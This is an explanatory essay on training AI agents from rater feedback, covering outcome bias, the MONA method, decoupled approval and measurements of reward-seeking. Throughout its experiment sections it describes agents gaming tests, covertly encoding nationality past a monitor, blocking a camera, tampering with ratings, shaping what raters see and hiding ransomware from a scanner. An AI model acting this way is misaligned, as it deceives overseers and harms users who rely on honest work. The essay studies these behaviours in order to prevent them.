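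The figures also don't show which kind of case is more common. In a separate sample from December 2025, the researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. But a user who regrets a message may never return to say so, and the researchers think both figures are probably too low.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from larger batches barely changed how common such answers were. One remedy they suggest is training on long-term outcomes for users. If users supply the ratings themselves, this would probably help more with regretted messages than with conspiracy theories.

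### Raters whose preferences have changed

A chatbot can also change what a customer wants. Suppose it persuades the customer that 4K is enough, and the customer buys a 4K TV and loves it. The hindsight rating will be high and sincere whether the chatbot was giving good advice or helping the shop clear excess stock.

Liang and colleagues' experiments don't allow for this possibility, because each simulated customer has a fixed requirement that the chatbot can't alter. The definitions of foresight and hindsight value also assume fixed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, how much a person values an event depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change this state.

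One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values the first exposure at −100 and, once he has changed, values each later one at +100. Three exposures therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him, and each further exposure adds another 100 to that total.

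Bob already knows what he has been reading and is glad of it, so showing him the consequences doesn't help. The same goes for Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice then ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

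Judging everything by the preferences people had before the AI influenced them would protect Bob, but it would also hold people to preferences they might have been better off losing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the outset, when he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that keeps serving those initial values will encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. A shop would face a milder version of this problem if it asked customers to write down their requirements before the chat and judged their purchases against the list. A customer who listed 8K as a requirement, then learned that hardly any films come in 8K and sensibly bought a cheaper TV, would count as badly served.

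Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as the initial or current ones. Each either rewards some influence that looks undesirable or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations. This is partly because we can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and most people would say the child's teacher had succeeded.

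Theorem 1 is a reason to wait as long as possible before collecting ratings, because seeing more steps reduces the error from the unseen future. But if the agent stays in contact with the rater, a longer wait also gives it more time to change what the rater wants. This problem hardly arises when the rater is judging a television, because the chat is already over. It is much more serious for a companion or therapy chatbot that people talk to every day, because the effects that matter most are slow and the rater keeps talking to the agent throughout the wait.

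### Good and bad luck

Some errors in hindsight ratings occur without manipulation. A reckless decision can turn out better than a sensible one. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In one scenario, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Twenty students rated pairs of medical decisions like this on a scale from −3 to 3, and on average they rated the same decision 0.7 points higher when it turned out well. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes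 should count, seven said no, although those seven had shown the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. A later experiment made that explanation implausible by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his thinking 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated the choice 15.1 on average if told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if told it would have won. So although telling raters about the alternatives would have exposed the overpriced dishwasher, it can also make their ratings depend on luck.

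Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart scenario with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Most participants thought outcomes should count. Among the 44 who thought they shouldn't, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96, which suggests that telling raters to ignore luck won't be enough to remove the effect. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

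One explanation is that people who see a bad outcome think it was likely all along. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which people who learned of a harmful outcome judged the harm to have been more probable and therefore blamed the person responsible more. Evidence for related effects is less consistent. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful and two failed replications of a 1975 experiment on how knowing an outcome changes its perceived probability. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm that chance outcomes affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was. The bias in ratings of decision quality looks well supported, but it may not extend to every kind of judgment.

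Baron and Hershey point out that judging a decision by its outcome makes sense when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge about it. A customer rating the shop's chatbot is in this position, because only the chatbot has access to the specifications and training may have given it a habit of misstating them. If the television turns out not to display 8K, the customer is right to think worse of the advice.

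Luck also matters less in training than in a malpractice trial, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, while a doctor may face a single verdict. If an agent can't influence its luck, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out, and actions that usually turn out well will get higher scores. Outcome bias then acts largely as noise, which increases the amount of data needed but doesn't push the agent in any particular direction.

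Averaging ratings fails for rare disasters, because rating scales have a lowest score. Suppose an agent can tidy a company's files quickly without making a backup, which works 99 times in 100 and destroys the company's records the other time. Raters give 5 out of 5 when it works and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 4.96. The careful method takes longer and always gets 4.5. Training will favour the shortcut, however much the lost records were worth, because raters can't score the loss below 1.

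Raters who notice the missing backup could mark the agent down even when nothing goes wrong, but outcome bias makes them less likely to do so. Simulated outcomes have an advantage over real ones because a simulator can run the same action many times. A rater who sees the shortcut succeed in one run and wipe out the records in another is more likely to judge the decision itself than a rater who sees only the real outcome.

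## Agents that plan ahead to shape what raters later see

If an agent keeps acting until it is rated, it can influence what the rater sees. Suppose the shop's assistant also handles deliveries, and customers rate the whole service a week after the television arrives. During the chat, the assistant asks for permission to write the delivery report itself. This slightly annoys the customer and lowers the immediate reward by 0.1. A week later, the customer reads a glowing report instead of a lukewarm one and gives a rating that is 0.6 higher.

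The assistant doesn't have to plan this. If it happens to ask in a few practice runs, those runs get better ratings, so ordinary reinforcement learning makes it more likely to ask again, and to repeat the other actions in those runs.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (*myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*) to remove this reinforcement even when nobody can tell that the report is misleading.

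### Three ways to score an action

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that leads to the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T

where T is the last step and γ is the discount factor. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, r_i. This is the same as setting γ to 0. A myopic assistant has no reason to ask for permission to write the report, but it also has no reason to look up a television's specifications, since that takes time now and pays off only when the right set arrives.

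MONA therefore adds an approval term, A_i, and maximises r_i + A_i. A_i is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The table works through the example with made-up numbers and no discounting, assuming the rater can see why looking up specifications would help but sees no benefit in the assistant writing the customer's report.

| Action | Immediate reward | Effect on the final rating | Approval | Ordinary score | Myopic score | MONA score |
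|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to write the delivery report | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Look up the specifications | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the request, myopic training favours doing nothing, and MONA favours the research. An agent trained with MONA still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the rater.

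Approval can come from people, a reward model, a handwritten rule or a model applying written principles. It can also be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a whole research project could go into judging one action, as long as the rater doesn't observe the action's consequences.

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval for an action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect after it, an agent that maximises r_i + A_i at each step is also optimal over the whole task. If the approval is instead based on the results expected from a competent but suboptimal expert, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

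In these proofs, however, reward means the reward the system records. A perfect forecaster of the final rating would approve the request to write the delivery report, because the request raises the rating. MONA's protection depends on raters approving what they think is good for the customer rather than what will score well.

### What the agent still gains from controlling

Farquhar and colleagues formalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark what the agent maximises. In the diagram for ordinary training, arrows lead from the action a_i to the state s_i it directly affects, then to s_(i+1) and each later state in turn. Each state also has an arrow to its own reward, and the agent maximises all of these rewards. The MONA diagram has the same chain of states, but the agent maximises only the immediate reward and the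 approval, which both depend on s_i.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to something it maximises. Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper follows directly from this result. An ordinary agent choosing action a_i has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i onward. A MONA agent has one over s_i, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

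Under MONA, the assistant's request can still affect who writes the delivery report, but that effect no longer changes the score for the request.

The agent can still gain approval by making a single action look good, for example by falsely answering "yes, it's 8K" in one message. MONA therefore can't fix sycophancy or the other ways an agent inflates a foresight rating, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If anything, letting the agent explain its action before the rater approves it, which they allow, makes this kind of reward hacking more likely.

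The length of a step matters a lot. If the shop treats a whole chat as one step, the assistant can use nine messages to win the customer's trust and the tenth to sell them the wrong television, and training will reinforce all ten. The researchers advise making steps no longer than a rater can evaluate accurately. Nobody knows how short that is for a very capable agent, but it might be very short.

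Hindsight ratings, by contrast, discourage the lie but can reward the assistant for doctoring the delivery report. Farquhar and colleagues discuss hindsight simulation but argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to keep foresight ratings and tackle single-step reward hacking by other means, such as tools that help raters judge difficult work. They expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect, but they call this a pragmatic argument and don't prove it.

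### Easy tests for its own code

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long code.

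The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that MONA didn't use the reward for the program to train the model to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting its control over the tests. When a problem called for sorting a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but its programs did worse on thorough tests the researchers held back. Both agents tried such tricks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

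Signs of this may have appeared earlier. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents seemed to be getting better at programming and the reward didn't yet show a problem, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. For a problem about capitalising words in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences.

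### Hidden information in a loan summary

In the second environment, the same model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. It first wrote a summary of each application, and a monitor deducted up to one point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. It then saw only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. It gained one point if its decision matched the recorded answer and lost one if it didn't.

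The researchers designed the data so that an agent would score higher by using nationality. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the recorded answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. Without using nationality, an agent could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored more because it had learned to convey nationality through subtle differences in how it presented the same facts, and the monitor almost never penalised it.

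To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the recorded answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed.

A slanted summary might influence any reader, in which case the trick would need only one step, writing the summary. To check, the researchers also gave the summaries to a copy of the model without this training. Early on, the ordinary agent did little better than the copy when deciding from its own summaries. Its advantage later grew, which suggests that it had learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way.

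In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, with the ordinary agent still not mentioning nationality openly and still conveying it covertly. The penalty therefore can't have been necessary for the concealment, and the researchers changed their explanation of the result.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. If it almost never used nationality openly, training had few examples of open use to reinforce, however much the monitor rewarded them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes the same general point with a simple model of training, where the solution an agent learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries at the start.

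This makes the experiment weaker evidence for the popular idea that penalising an agent for visible misconduct teaches it to hide the misconduct. Farquhar and colleagues hold a version of this idea, comparing training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. That may well happen in other settings, but the loan agent concealed nationality even when openness was rewarded. The experiment does support the claim that rewarding a later decision can teach an agent to put information that a monitor doesn't notice into its earlier work. Cutting the link between the decision's reward and the summary prevented this, but removing the monitor's penalty probably wouldn't have.

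### A blocked camera

The third environment is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera watching the hole. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want the agent to push in just one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The extra point offsets the penalty for 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera earns more whenever there is time to push in both boxes.

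For MONA's approval, the researchers calculated how well a policy that always did the task as intended would do, on average, from each position. They then trained neural networks with PPO, the algorithm used in the shop experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from DeepMind's released data, then tests approval from learned models.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
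|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to block the camera every time. Farquhar and colleagues found that this agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one trained from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to block the camera.

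The researchers also varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they found a horizon that let it do so without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could safely use a longer horizon. A real-world developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

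The camera experiment is an easy test for MONA, because the researchers could calculate the approval from a perfect solution they already had. The two language-model environments had more realistic raters, who missed a lot, such as how little the tests covered, and MONA still prevented the hack. But those tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

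Ordinary training doesn't always produce a profitable long-term plan. In an auction environment that the researchers left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. They could have earned more by letting the agent with the higher limit win each auction for a penny. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but this never became a stable habit, and both ended up bidding up to their limits, just as agents trained with MONA did. The researchers blame their training set-up.

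### What raters can't foresee

A drawback of MONA is that agents also don't learn good long-term plans that raters fail to understand. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game first looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. A rater judging the move when AlphaGo made it would probably have given it a low score.

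MONA also gives raters more work, because they have to judge a message before the customer replies, whereas with ordinary training a shop can wait for the reply to find out whether the message was helpful. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, since people could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems, and for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

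### Goals that outlast the training horizon

Theorem 3.1 describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained model pursues. Richard Ngo raised this problem in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*. An agent that gets feedback on one action at a time can still learn to think many steps ahead. Competent raters may encourage this, because the actions they find most promising are often parts of a good long-term plan. An assistant that has learned to treat a well-rated sale as its goal could work out during a chat that writing the delivery report would help.

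Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA can't rule this out. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, but a model with a stable character might still pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

They also admit that a shorter horizon doesn't guarantee less reward hacking, even with perfect optimisation. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore end up on a high-reward long path by luck, and it might likewise start a long reward hack because the first step happens to be rewarded. They argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, because long plans that look good but are harmful are hard to find by chance in the real world.

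This addresses the worry about accidents well, but an agent that has learned a long-term goal can influence later ratings on purpose. MONA's main protection against such an agent is the raters' approval. If raters dislike the assistant's request to write the report, they give it less reward and training makes it rarer. If they think the request is harmless, training neither encourages nor discourages it, and the assistant can keep asking for its own reasons. This is still better than ordinary training, which would reinforce the request because of the rating that follows.

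### Models that side with the rater

Wanting to please raters would give an agent one reason to shape what they see. This goal is hard to detect because a model that wants a good rating acts like one that wants to do the job well whenever the rater rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define *reward-seeking* as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the rater rewards.

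The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. One copy learns that its rater prefers one style of Python code, called list comprehensions, while its developers prefer another, called for-loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (share of list comprehensions when the rater prefers them) − (share when the developers prefer them)

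If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the rater's favour. The gap is zero if neither preference affects the model's choice, and negative if the model follows its developers' preference over the rater's. Because the copies differ only in which party prefers list comprehensions, the articles can't produce the gap just by making list comprehensions more familiar.

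They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the rater in conflicts with either users or developers. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small throughout training. In a separate example from late in such training, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a rater that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

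The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether the researchers had taught it that its rater rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. This made much less difference to the early version.

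Two checks suggest that the measure works. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained models to please users, developers or the rater, and on short Python tasks the measure correctly identified which party a model had been trained to please. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points.

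The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also didn't test whether models lay the groundwork for a later rating, since choosing a coding style takes only one step. Still, a model that favors its rater over its users would have an incentive to lay such groundwork if it had the chance.

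### Why reward-seeking might spread

Several researchers have tried to explain when training makes a trait such as reward-seeking more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average level. In the equation's simplest form, the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and relative success, where 1 is average success. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers show some trait, and training makes those answers 1.5 times as frequent. The covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the share rises by five percentage points to 15%.

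A trait can therefore spread without causing high rewards, as long as it tends to appear alongside what causes them. But if no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and training can't make it more common. The equation closely matched the changes in the paper's simulations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

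Varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. An assistant trained only in a television shop can do well with habits that are useless elsewhere, such as always recommending the bestseller. If it also trains on programming, bookkeeping and travel planning, working out what the rater wants and providing it helps in every task, so every task can reinforce this behaviour. *Physics of RL* explores this in a simple mathematical model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis, but if true it would be a problem for developers, who usually want varied training because it makes agents more useful.

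Myopic training might produce a different version of the trait. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also expect related motivations, with different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward over the whole episode, so it might ask to write the delivery report. A model that wanted approval only for its current message might lie about the television, but it would have no reason to ask to write the report. MONA seems more likely to encourage this narrower motivation, though none of these studies tested that.

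Switching to MONA after ordinary training may not be enough to remove a learned hack. In the camera experiment, the switch quickly removed an established hack, but the agent was simple and the approval was perfect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four test environments learned shortcuts such as expressing too much confidence that they were right or changing a score field they could access. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, sometimes while the models' normal performance scores stayed the same or improved.

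## How far approval may depend on outcomes

MONA only works if raters approve actions without seeing what those actions led to, so they lose what is often their best evidence. Training on approval was proposed before MONA, and the first proposal didn't forbid raters to look at outcomes.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in a 2014 essay that now appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent, Arthur, estimates how a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Outcomes affect Arthur's choice only insofar as they would affect Hugh's ratings.

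Christiano's main argument was that mistakes would do less damage if agents were guided by approval. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users. If Hugh, the human rater, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, does careless work, and people will soon notice unless Hugh has approved of hiding it. Developers also have to decide less in advance, because Hugh can judge new situations as they arise. A follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, considers an agent that might take its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants, a plan Hugh could reject without being exceptionally intelligent.

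The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. Christiano proposed addressing this by making Hugh more capable. Since Arthur only predicts the rating, the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, many assistants, powerful computers and even "the benefit of hindsight".

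The essay also shows how a rater's extra knowledge can encourage an agent to take a bad risk. Arthur wants to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should give risky behaviour a lower rating even when it turns out well, and make the rating for a collapse as bad as the collapse itself. If a collapse scored −1,000, crossing would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01. Raters who see outcomes but use a narrow rating scale encourage the same kind of gamble as in the missing-backup example.

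### Rating one action while taking another

Even if raters judge only actions, an agent may be able to tamper with the ratings before they reach it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in which the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and submits the other to the rater, and training uses only that rating. The rater usually has no outcome to look at, because the agent hasn't carried out the submitted action.

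Suppose the shop's assistant can describe the products, which the rater values at 1, or press a hidden button, which the rater values at 0 but which adds 5 to the next rating. Under ordinary training, describing the products earns 1 and pressing the button earns 5. Under decoupled approval, if the assistant presses the button half the time, every submitted action gains 2.5 on average. Describing the products then scores 3.5 and pressing the button scores 2.5, so describing the products still leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

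The general proof is short. Let δ be the rater's true approval of the submitted action, c the distortion caused by the action taken, and g the change in the agent's parameters that would make the submitted action likelier. The average update is

E[(δ + c) × g] = E[δ × g] + E[c] × E[g] = E[δ × g]

The agent draws the two actions independently, so the expected product of the distortion and g is the product of their expectations. E[g] is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely.

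The proof assumes that tampering changes the rating of every submitted action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise the ratings of that same action. An example would be a message that persuades the rater that confident claims are helpful, which would raise the approval of further confident claims.

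The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The system stores each rating as the distance between two blocks in the room, so the agent can change a rating by pushing the blocks. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the learning algorithms Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
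| Myopic, with approval of the action taken | 26% / 18% | 9.5 / 13.4 |
| Myopic, with decoupled approval | 12% / 6% | 11.9 / 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row presumably reflects accidental bumps, so decoupling removed most or all of the deliberate tampering. The myopic agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples but didn't seek them out, as MONA's theory predicts.

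However, the approval in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was accurate by design. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a good rater despite an insecure channel, but it provides little evidence about raters whom the agent can fool.

### Rating steps or final answers

The dispute has a simpler version in mathematics, where a developer can reward a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or rate each step of the working (process supervision). In 2022, Uesato and a different group of colleagues compared the two on school word problems. Both methods produced similar shares of correct answers, but feedback on the steps left fewer correct answers resting on faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that, on harder problems, a reward model trained on step ratings was also better at picking out solutions with correct answers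 than one trained on final answers.

Developers have since trained reasoning models heavily on whether the final answer is right, which is convenient when software can check the answer. Researchers have also found cheaper ways to rate steps, such as measuring how often attempts that continue from a step reach the right answer. These ratings apply to individual steps but depend on outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues exclude them from MONA.

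Rating each step doesn't by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. In the MONA paper's coding and loan experiments, agents trained without MONA learned the hacks despite step ratings, because later rewards still reinforced earlier steps. Developers therefore must decide both what the rater may look at and how far back later rewards should reinforce earlier steps, and MONA restricts both.

### Six ways to build approval

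Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Each gives the agent something more to influence:

1. **The rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** An action earns approval if it would help the rater. The shop's assistant gains nothing by asking to write the delivery report, because an honest rater who took over would have no use for that permission. The agent can still make the action sound more helpful than it is. The drawback is that the rater has to know how to do the whole task.
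2. **The rater predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.** This asks less of the rater, since judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. The agent can now also gain by making the rater too optimistic about what it will do next. The researchers expect this often to be the right choice, and used it in their main experiments.
3. **The rater consults a stronger predictor**, such as a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that the designers wouldn't want this. The agent can then gain from any trick the predictor foresees, even if the rater doesn't know about it.
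4. **The rater finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result determines the approval.** The agent can now gain by steering what the rater does. It can take the first step of a hack and nudge the rater into completing it unknowingly.
5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** Now the agent can prepare its own later moves as well. The only protection left is that it can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
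6. **The agent finishes the task in reality, and the rater works out the approval from the final reward.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, and the agent can gain by influencing anything that affects that reward.

The prediction market is the most surprising item because nobody in it observes an outcome. Its forecasts can still lead to approval of the hack, because traders earn money by predicting the score, not by judging whether it measures what it should. A more accurate forecaster is therefore safer only if the score it predicts measures what people want.

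The ranking is based on argument. Farquhar and colleagues left measuring how safety and performance change from one method to the next for future work, but they did test one case in which someone other than the agent finishes the task.

### A frozen model finishes the task

The test used the loan task, where MONA had kept the agent from conveying nationality through its summaries. In the new version, a frozen model, one that training doesn't change, read the summary and made a loan decision. That decision's score became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained myopically, so its own later decision had no effect on the reward for its summary.

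The hack quickly came back. The agent learned to write more favourable summaries for one nationality than for the other, and their tone swayed the frozen model's decisions. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions too.

The ordinary agent in the main experiment had used the same trick, often subtly, in its summaries. Two applicants were identical apart from nationality, both earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113. The agent described the ratio of debt to income as very low for the Welsh applicant, whom the records favoured, but wrote of the English one that "this extremely low margin needs careful consideration". At other times it made a decent application look doubtful by pointing out that it lacked a credit history, although all the applications did.

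Farquhar and colleagues describe this as multi-step hacking returning, but that label needs some qualification. They compare it to an early strategy of the ordinary agent that needed little coordination between its summary and its decision. Here the trained agent only has to slant the summary, and another model, which isn't part of the hack, makes the decision. Myopic training alone therefore doesn't protect against this kind of hack, because if approval depends on what happens next, the agent can gain by influencing whoever acts next.

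### Approval from a learned model

Real developers won't have the perfect approval, based purely on prediction, that Farquhar and colleagues could calculate for their camera task. Heath tried to learn such approval from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

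In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Training lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole isn't good enough to block a camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the training method prevents it. Heath acknowledges this and notes that most configurations had only one run.

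Even a full-length success would leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is preventing hacks that nobody has noticed. MONA's main advantage is that it works in that case, whereas training the model that recognises the hack requires labelled examples of it. Heath also did not test approval based on simulated outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that agents with very noisy approval hacked more in the camera task than agents with no approval, although the agents without approval had to look further ahead to learn the task.

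### What raters miss without outcomes

Raters who judge a plan before seeing its outcome can reject a good plan because it looks bad, as Christiano's chess example and AlphaGo's 37th move both show. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that agents might get novel strategies approved by explaining them before the rater judges them. But the shop's chatbot also uses a persuasive explanation to sell a television that doesn't display 8K. The less a rater understands a plan, the more approval depends on how well the agent argues for it.

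Farquhar and colleagues reply that Go is a special case because its rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be flawed, an incomprehensible plan that scores well could be better than anything people have thought of, or it could have led to a situation where the score no longer measures what the designers wanted. Raters often can't tell which.

They imagine that an agent trained to make money using a computer discovers ransomware. Its developers scan all outgoing code for malware. If they train the agent against this scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the malicious code to evade detection. An agent trained with MONA has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look any better to the rater. The money in this example is real and the agent hasn't faked any accounts, so a rater who sees only the profit will approve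 of the crime.

Raters should therefore be allowed more outcome information when the outcome reflects more of what people care about. If software can check a proof, the result reflects nearly all of it, so ignoring the result would be wasteful, but a month's profit reflects much less.

Small compromises are also possible. In the online discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a commenter who appears to be Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, recommends letting raters of computer-using agents see the screen that immediately follows each action. A rater who isn't paying attention might approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. Seeing the next screen would help the rater catch such mistakes. It would also give the agent a reason to make that one screen look good, but not to prepare for later screens.

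### Why the experiments point in opposite directions

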